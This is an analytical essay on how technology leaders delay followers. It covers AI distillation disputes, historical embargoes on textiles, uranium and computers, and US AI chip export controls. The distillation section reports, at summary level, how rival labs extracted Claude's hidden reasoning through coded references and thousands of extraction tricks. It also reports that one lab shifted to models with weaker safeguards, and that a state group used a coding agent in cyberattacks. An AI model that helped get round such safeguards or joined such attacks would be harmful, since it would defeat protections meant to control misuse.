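A follower that obtains leaked research methods still has to pay to train its own models, but the methods improve every model it trains from then on. Methods are also hard to guard, since an employee can explain an important idea in a few minutes. Ord guesses that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. That guess may be too pessimistic, because the Soviet spy network was unusually good. But the AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, well inside that range.

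Sometimes rivals can learn enough from a product itself to build their own version. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and hid most of this working from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which also works through problems in writing first. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so R1 may not show how fast a laboratory can follow from a demonstration alone.

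Distillation passes on part of a model's skill by training another model on its answers, and even a few thousand answers can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there took about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. They warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could be left waiting for others' breakthroughs. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need advanced chips.

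### Can a laboratory keep its weights from a state?

RAND concluded in 2024 that the leading laboratories were not on track to withstand a state's attempts to steal their weights, and would probably need government help to do so. Parrack repeated that judgement in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 2026). He writes that China could take much or all of the American lead "overnight" if it can distil American models, steal their weights or copy their algorithms.

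Parrack relies on the RAND study rather than on new tests of the laboratories, and attackers have gained powerful tools since 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a campaign from September 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the campaign succeeded in a small number of cases. They note that such campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. A careful laboratory can fix those, but it would still face human spies, insiders and whatever methods a state saves for its most valuable targets, so RAND's pessimism is probably still justified.

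### The distillation dispute of 2026

Rivals can distill a leader's model without breaking into its systems, by training their own models on answers the leader sells. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China, so developers there use them through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts under false identities and resell access.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

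The numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days in its period.

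| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

During its two weeks, DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day as Moonshot. Alibaba's total is five times the figure Anthropic gave the senators in June, so either the campaign grew quickly over the summer or Anthropic had traced more of it. The other two companies gathered answers less directly, SenseTime by buying transcripts from data vendors and MiniMax by setting up its own proxy service behind a shell company.

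The American government took up the accusations. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, to build its Kimi K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies said that Chinese developers had been extracting American models' abilities since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". But by mid-October Washington had not put any of the accused developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

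The four companies in the advisory did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, said distillation is common practice among developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

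Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a reply to Kratsios from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. Xia is right that Moonshot cannot have built all of K3 from Fable's answers in two weeks. But a developer can add distilled answers late in training, and Anthropic had first launched Fable in June, before an American export order led it to withdraw the model for a time. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports a stronger objection from outside researchers, who saw no evidence for Kratsios's claim. Some of them pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

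Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to make large-scale copying very likely, though Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. The figures do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no measurements. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, which hints at how useful distillation is.

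### What the defences achieved

Anthropic's countermeasures show how a leader can make copying harder without ending it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba, which had been using them, quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The full text of Claude's reasoning is the most useful part for training another model, so Anthropic had Claude show users a summary instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full text by saving a coded reference to it and getting Claude to expand that reference in a new session. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

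A follower can also turn to a less careful supplier. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. A country's protection therefore depends heavily on its least protected good model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. But keeping a model from the public means giving up most of its customers.

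The clearest sign of a delay came in November, when Z.ai missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, which would make the delay a month or two. The same source said that new American limits on computing power could push the release into 2027, so even here it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from protecting knowledge and how much from withholding chips.

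## Withholding materials, machines and skilled workers

A follower that has the drawings still needs materials, machines and people who know how to use them. A leader that controls one of these can refuse to supply it and press others to refuse as well. Such an embargo delays the follower for as long as four conditions hold:

- The input is necessary. The follower can't get the same result without it.
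- It is scarce. The small amounts that leak out are not enough for the follower's needs.
- Few suppliers control it, and all of them refuse to sell.
- It is slow to replace. Opening a mine, developing a machine tool or training a workforce takes years.

If one condition fails, the embargo soon stops working. Goswami draws a similar list of conditions from cases in nuclear technology, space and supercomputing. He adds that narrow embargoes work better because broad ones are harder to enforce and give the target more reason to develop its own substitutes.

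A shortage usually delays a rival for less time than the shortage lasts, because the rival can do other work while it waits. A battery company that has to wait two years for lithium can build its factory in the meantime. It loses only six months if the factory takes 18 months to build, and nothing if the factory takes three years.

An input that keeps improving stays hard to replace for longer, because a follower that learns to make this year's version still lacks next year's. Uranium doesn't improve, but computers and AI chips do. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the computing power of NVIDIA's data-centre chips has doubled in less than two years.

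### British textile machines

British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the eighteenth century, and Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or emigrating with a skilled trade. From 1749 it was a crime to entice any British or Irish artisan to work abroad. An Irish act of 1785 punished anyone who recruited textile workers for a foreign employer with a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone who exported the tools was fined £200 and lost the equipment.

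Parliament was responding to recruitment by foreign agents. John Holker, a Jacobite from near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades, collecting tools and samples and luring English workmen to France, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French agents still visited English workshops and offered high wages. Employers in France used contracts, debts and a passport system to keep the workers from leaving, and sent some of them back to England to fetch the latest machines and more recruits.

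Rivals needed the machines to compete with British mills, and at first Britain was almost the only source. But mechanics who emigrated could build them abroad. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774, and by the following year he had built a spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine that spins many threads at once, in Philadelphia. James Hargreaves had patented the jenny only in 1770. Emigrants could lie about their trade. When customs officers in Boston asked the cutler Samuel Mearbeck whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England with his tools, he quoted a satirical verse about oaths, and they laughed and wrote it down.

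A machine was much less useful without a mechanic. In 1783 a spinning mule, a newer machine that spun finer thread, reached Philadelphia from England, and Hague could not put it together. Samuel Slater had more success with the water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769. He decided to leave Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a builder of textile machines. By the end of 1790 he had water frames running in Rhode Island.

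British engineers disagreed in the 1820s about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay and other London engineers thought the French could copy the improved machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model was not enough and a copyist needed a full-sized machine. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said the French had obtained English machines but had "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects that Maudslay overestimated foreigners because he was judging by his own workshop, which had precision tools they lacked. Jeremy also finds that skilled people mattered most when a country was first adopting a technology. Once the country had its own mechanics, it could adopt later improvements from drawings and samples.

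The ban on emigration was therefore probably more useful than the ban on exporting machines, but Parliament ended it first, in 1824, and kept machine exports under customs control until 1843. Other parts of the policy also conflicted. For example, Parliament wanted to keep textile equipment at home, but it exempted the cards used to comb fibres because exporting them created jobs. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) examines the records of the Board of Trade, which helped run the policy, and concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite officials' great ingenuity.

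The United States thus got the jenny about five years after its patent and a successful water frame after 21. The bans account for only part of either delay. America was at war with Britain for eight of those 21 years, and it had few mechanics and little capital. The laws may have delayed a particular machine by a few years, but a delay of twenty seems very unlikely.

### Uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the rights to uranium and thorium, which a reactor can also turn into bomb material. To locate the uranium, General Groves's staff went through tens of thousands of documents and collected information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's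 personal bank account. In 1945 the trust persuaded Belgium to grant it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, the main source of rich ore.

The 97 percent figure that historians quote for the Combined Development Trust's control of uranium refers to the output of countries already producing it, not to all the uranium in the ground. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, gave much lower shares for poorer ore.

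| Source of uranium | Share of the trust's countries | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial use | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, whatever the cost | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves told the Secretary of War that complete control was impossible. He also assumed that an atomic project could manage with a working stock of 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so a rival needed little by the standards of world mining. But he thought the Soviet Union could not use its own ore unless "costs of production are completely disregarded".

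Stalin's government did disregard them. It sent geologists all over the country, but the promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were so remote that mining them required years of construction. Most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which Soviet troops had occupied at the end of the war. By 1948 the mines were producing enough for an industrial programme.

Until then the project relied heavily on uranium that Soviet teams had found in defeated Germany. Ord reports that Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, believed this uranium brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If he was right, a shortage of uranium was delaying the reactor, since extra ore would not otherwise have sped it up. The embargo would then have delayed the reactor by about another year if American troops had reached those stocks first.

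Even after the Soviets had used the German uranium, the shortage of ore plausibly delayed their bomb by about one year. A delay of more than two years is unlikely, because the reactors, chemical plants and bomb design would have taken much of that time anyway. The American project, which had plenty of ore, provides a rough comparison. It took 34 months from Groves's appointment in September 1942 to the Trinity test, while the Soviet Union took 48 months from the creation of its Special Committee to its own test. Ore was not the only reason for the 14-month difference. Soviet scientists saved time by copying a design that spies had given them, but their industry lost time recovering from the German invasion.

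Uranium met three of the conditions very well. No bomb could be made without it, the trust controlled nearly all production at the time, and new mines took years to open. The trust still failed to keep uranium from the Soviet Union because only rich ore was scarce. Low-grade ore is common, and a government can extract uranium from it by mining and processing more rock. That takes money and labour but no secret knowledge, so the trust could only make Soviet uranium more expensive.

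### CoCom

From January 1950 the United States and its allies tried to apply the same approach to almost every technology with a military use. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, kept one list for atomic energy, one for weapons and one for "dual-use" goods, with both civilian and military uses. One of the tests for the dual-use list, quoted by Wrubel (1989) in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, covered goods in which the communist countries had a deficiency they were "not likely to overcome", which is close to asking whether an input is slow to replace.

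CoCom was vulnerable because it depended on agreement among the suppliers. It was not based on a treaty, and members that ignored its rules faced no penalties. An exception to the embargo needed unanimous consent, but each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale before the committee. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were not members, and Soviet buyers could get some embargoed goods there.

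Members also had different amounts of trade to lose. Trade with the communist countries made up 1.7 percent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. In 1976 the American firm Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government refused, then changed its mind because a French company was already selling similar presses. CoCom still rejected the sale, on the grounds that France had never admitted to supplying any, so the embargo stopped the American firm while the Soviet Union got presses from the French one.

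### Soviet computers

Computers were among the goods that CoCom controlled most tightly, and the Soviet Union fell far behind in them. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) gives dates that show the lag. The first Soviet computer that stored its own program began working in 1951, two years after the first British one. The transistor version of the most important Soviet model appeared in late 1964, six years after the first large transistor computer went on sale in the United States. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, reached medium-sized Soviet computers in 1972 or 1973, about seven years after American ones.

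The gap in production was even wider. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series machines between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their main model and its transistor version in 15 years.

Goodman attributes the lag mainly to Soviet decisions and the Soviet economic system. Party leaders and generals saw little need for computers outside scientific calculation until the 1960s, and he thinks the military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them. Moscow's own travel restrictions kept Soviet engineers from learning from Western ones. Planners rewarded factories for the number of processors they made, so factories neglected printers, disk drives and repairs. Replacing a faulty part, which took hours or days in America, could take a year. At one institute in Uzbekistan, a costly new computer overheated in a room without air conditioning, and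 the machines ran three hours a day instead of the planned 15.

According to Goodman, the Western technology that did reach Soviet users also made little difference before 1970, except in a narrow technical sense. This is strong evidence that the embargo had a small effect in those years, because if Soviet users gained little from the Western computers and documents they had, more of them would probably not have helped much.

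The argument is weaker for the 1970s. By then the Soviet leadership wanted computers throughout the economy and had chosen to get them by copying IBM. With its Eastern European allies, it developed the Ryad, a family of machines based on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. Six of the seven Ryad models went on show in Moscow in May 1973, and two of the designs were not really compatible with the rest. Goodman himself writes that Soviet plans now depended on a large and continuing flow of technology from the West. A country in that position is much easier to hurt with an embargo.

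*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis, goes further and argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap far more than anybody expected. It places the turning point in 1967, when the United States agreed to let its allies sell production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe. Within months, the Soviet government moved resources from its own computer research to acquiring foreign designs. Soviet progress then depended on what the West would sell and what spies could steal. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one".

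Cappiello infers a link between the American and Soviet decisions largely because the Soviet one came so soon after. But Goodman dates the first Soviet machines built around IBM's instruction set to 1966 and 1967, and he sees a preference for proven American models in decisions from the start of the 1960s. The Soviet Union would probably have copied IBM even without the new licences. Cappiello's account of the result is more convincing. Moscow cut its own research and came to rely on diffusion, which CoCom was restricting. Losing both at once makes a follower fall behind faster than losing only one.

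The embargo's share of the seven-year lag could therefore be anything from a few months to several years. In 1988 a committee led by Goodman found that export restrictions had kept some technologies out of communist countries, according to the news report *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*. The committee weighed this benefit against the growing disadvantage to American manufacturers, whose European and Asian customers needed permission to resell products containing American chips.

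### The machine tools for Soviet submarines

A submarine's propeller makes noise that an enemy can hear from far away, and a smoother, more precisely shaped propeller is quieter. Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how easily the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by this noise, and it began looking for better machines to cut propellers.

In April 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to supply the Soviet Union with four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once. CoCom rules banned the export to the Soviet bloc of machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba told the Japanese government that these had two. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied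 the control computers, which it described as suitable for simpler machines. A second contract in 1983 covered four five-axis machines, which Toshiba disguised as drilling machines.

American intelligence agencies estimated that the sale had gained the Soviet Union seven to ten years in propeller development, according to an unnamed Pentagon source in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* (1987). This is also an estimate of how much longer the embargo would have delayed Soviet propeller development if the sale had not breached it.

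The dates make it doubtful that the machines had so large an effect on the submarines themselves. The Victor III class, which surprised the US Navy with its quietness, entered service in 1978, three years before the first contract. The naval analyst Norman Polmar pointed out that the still quieter Akula was in the water by mid-1984. An interpreter who had worked with the Toshiba technicians said the machines were not ready for use until that autumn. King's College London dates the first two installations earlier, by December 1983, but even that left little time before the Akula was in the water. Soviet engineers had also quieted their submarines in ways that did not depend on precise propellers, by mounting the engines so that less vibration reached the hull and by making the reactor pumps quieter.

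The machines may have mattered more later. A shipyard can fit a better propeller to a submarine after launching it, and Polmar expected the machines to let the Soviets make good propellers faster and more cheaply. The machines probably did advance the Soviet submarine fleet as a whole, but by much less than seven to ten years.

The sale also shows why an embargo on machines is easier to break than one on materials. A reactor programme needs hundreds of tonnes of uranium, so one smuggled tonne hardly helps, but a single milling machine keeps cutting propellers for decades. It took only two dishonest companies to end this part of the embargo, one supplying the machines and the other the computers that controlled them.

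### The delays compared

The follower's lag is easy to date in most of these cases, but how much of it the embargo caused can only be estimated. In computing, it can hardly be estimated at all.

| Input withheld | Follower's lag | Delay the embargo probably caused | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machines and mechanics | 5 years for the jenny and 21 for the water frame, in the United States | At most a few years for each machine | Emigrating mechanics, long before the repeals of 1824 and 1843 |
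| Uranium | 4 years to the first Soviet test | About 1 year, and unlikely to be more than 2 | Captured German stocks, then low-grade ore |
| Computers | 2 years in 1951, about 7 in the early 1970s | Anything from months to several years | CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed |
| Propeller-milling machines | Not known | 7 to 10 years according to American intelligence, probably less | The illegal sales of 1981 and 1983 |

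The uranium case gives the firmest estimate of delay because Soviet engineers could not do without uranium, and both the amount of extra ore and the date it changed are known. The computer embargo lasted far longer, but its effect is harder to isolate because Soviet planners were also holding back the computer industry.

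## Withholding AI chips from China

The United States has been withholding advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. Like the uranium embargo, the ban targets an input that very few companies supply. Because chips keep improving, a ban on everything above a fixed level of performance also restricts more over time, even if the rule doesn't change.

### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

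An AI developer needs chips to run experiments, which are mostly small training runs that test ideas. It needs many more to train the model it plans to release. Running the finished model for customers and staff, which is called inference, also takes chips.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its next model needs all of them for three months. With 50,000 chips, the same run takes six months, and nobody can use the chips for experiments in the meantime. The developer can wait, train a smaller model, or take chips from paying customers. A shortage mainly slows the developer's own research, but it also slows some copying, because distilling a rival's model requires a training run too.

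The developer also has to connect the chips in one network. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* (2025) argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American one. It estimated that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But it projected that a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continued, and argued that China could not assemble that many from smuggled chips, less powerful chips made for export, and its own production.

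Compute for the largest AI training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). At that rate, the largest runs need about 18 times as much compute after two years. A developer whose stock of chips stays the same can still improve its models, because better algorithms get more out of each chip. But a leader can use better algorithms too, and it has more chips to run them on.

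### Where the controls bite

Making an AI chip involves four things that a government can try to withhold:

- Design. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and Huawei is the most important Chinese one.
- Lithography machines. These print the circuits on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that produce it. Chinese factories have to use older machines with deep ultraviolet light.
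- Fabrication. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips. American rules stop Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made there, so they depend on Chinese factories, above all those of SMIC.
- High-bandwidth memory. These stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

The controls hurt China most in lithography. In 2022 SMIC surprised experts by making chips at 7 nanometres, the name of a manufacturing generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). CSIS explains that SMIC split each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. McGuire thinks SMIC has been unable to get past 7 nanometres since. Nvidia's last chip of that generation, the A100, came out in 2020.

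Memory is also a bottleneck. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) in 2025. But a shortage of memory would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

The United States has more control over foreign suppliers than CoCom had. It claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so a Taiwanese factory can break American law by filling a Chinese order. Even so, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. That was about twice what SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce in 2025. Counting these dies as Chinese output overstates how much Chinese factories produced.

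### From the first ban to the H200

The United States has changed the controls almost every year, and not always in the same direction.

- October 2022: Washington bans the sale to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department widens the ban and closes loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. It also begins to require licences for companies elsewhere that have their headquarters in China.
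- December 2024: Washington adds high-bandwidth memory to the controls.
- January 2025: The departing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration says it will not enforce it.
- December 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will allow sales of Nvidia's H200, by far the most powerful AI chip that any administration has approved for China.
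- January 2026: Officials stop presuming that they will refuse H200 licences and begin to judge each application separately, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China to half of what American customers receive.
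- May 2026: BIS confirms that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

For their first three years, the controls allowed a large legal trade in AI chips. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, then designed others when Washington banned those. CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s sold before the 2023 rule banned them. It projected sales of another 1.9 million of their successors, mainly the H20, in 2024 and 2025. Together these would have made up more than half of the 4.6 million AI chips it expected China to have at the end of 2025. IFP's *The H20 Problem* warned of pending Chinese orders for over 1.3 million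 H20s, worth more than $16 billion. Any delay the controls caused before 2025 was therefore probably much smaller than their wording suggests.

The H200 licences changed little. McGuire feared that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, which would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. But Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. One reason may be that Beijing has been trying to do without American chips, as Rhodium Group notes.

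### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have got far more of their restricted chips by going around the controls than through licences. Smugglers bring some into China, while others stay in data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent them over the internet. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally until November 2026. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import advanced Nvidia servers could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

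The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how large this business became, and how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than three times as many as all of mainland China has received under the H200 licences. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of the remaining chips in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

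Data-centre capacity provides some of the evidence for smuggling elsewhere. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts, so it is hard to believe that all the servers stayed there. Chinese financing documents also suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers apparently belong to a drone distributor, whose supplier was part of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

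SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the total, putting the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. CSIS left smuggled chips out of its count of 4.6 million, so adding 1.5 million would raise that count by about a third. Computing power would rise by more, because smugglers have no reason to bring in weakened chips.

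Part of the evidence is in public trade records. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records in exports to China. Much of the difference arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the average machine arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia costs $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much.

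SemiAnalysis uses these statistics to identify at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. That would buy about 27,000 servers at $400,000 each, or some 220,000 chips if every server holds eight. The trade data support the claim of large-scale smuggling but cover only a fraction of the 1.5 gigawatts. For the rest, readers have to rely on tracking data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

Analysts also disagree about whether smuggling is growing. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a report on a Bloomberg broadcast, a researcher says smuggling appeared to peak between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, but allows that smugglers may have become better at hiding. Nanos and colleagues find that the average price of the servers rose sharply in 2026, which suggests that more of them held AI chips. Either way, controlled chips have become more expensive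 inside China, so supply has probably not kept up with demand.

Patel and colleagues argue that the United States can monitor what Chinese laboratories do on rented chips and can cut off their access almost instantly. A smuggled chip, by contrast, keeps working for its new owner for years, as did the milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviet Union.

### The rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to use this power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. It covers companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent, and does the same for Macau and every other country under an American arms embargo. BIS says it will review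 licence applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. In December 2025, McGuire named Colossus, which belongs to the American company xAI, as the largest data centre then in operation. It had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

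A data-centre owner cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, those that share work and data as a single system. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be enough for experiments and for serving customers, but a poor way to train a frontier model.

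Owners who bought their chips before the rule must also comply. Those already supplying a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Data centre owners who take on such customers later also need a licence.

The rule also has two measures against leaks. One requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The other makes it harder for foreign factories to treat a chip as outside the controls when its designer is in a restricted country or has a parent company there. This measure is meant to prevent a repeat of TSMC's production for Huawei.

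Some ways around the rule remain. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next. Chips that can run a large recommender system can usually train other AI models, and an inspector would find it hard to tell from outside which job they were doing. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

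The rule affected the trade at once. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

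### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the American lead in compute depend on what analysts count. CSIS expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. This count treats a weakened H20 as equal to Nvidia's best chip and omits smuggled and rented chips. The Bloomberg broadcast cited a tracker that measures computing power instead. By that measure, the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, a ratio of 7 to 1. The same researcher attributed the compute inside China in roughly equal parts to Chinese chips, legally imported chips and smuggled chips. If so, Chinese-made chips in China supply only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

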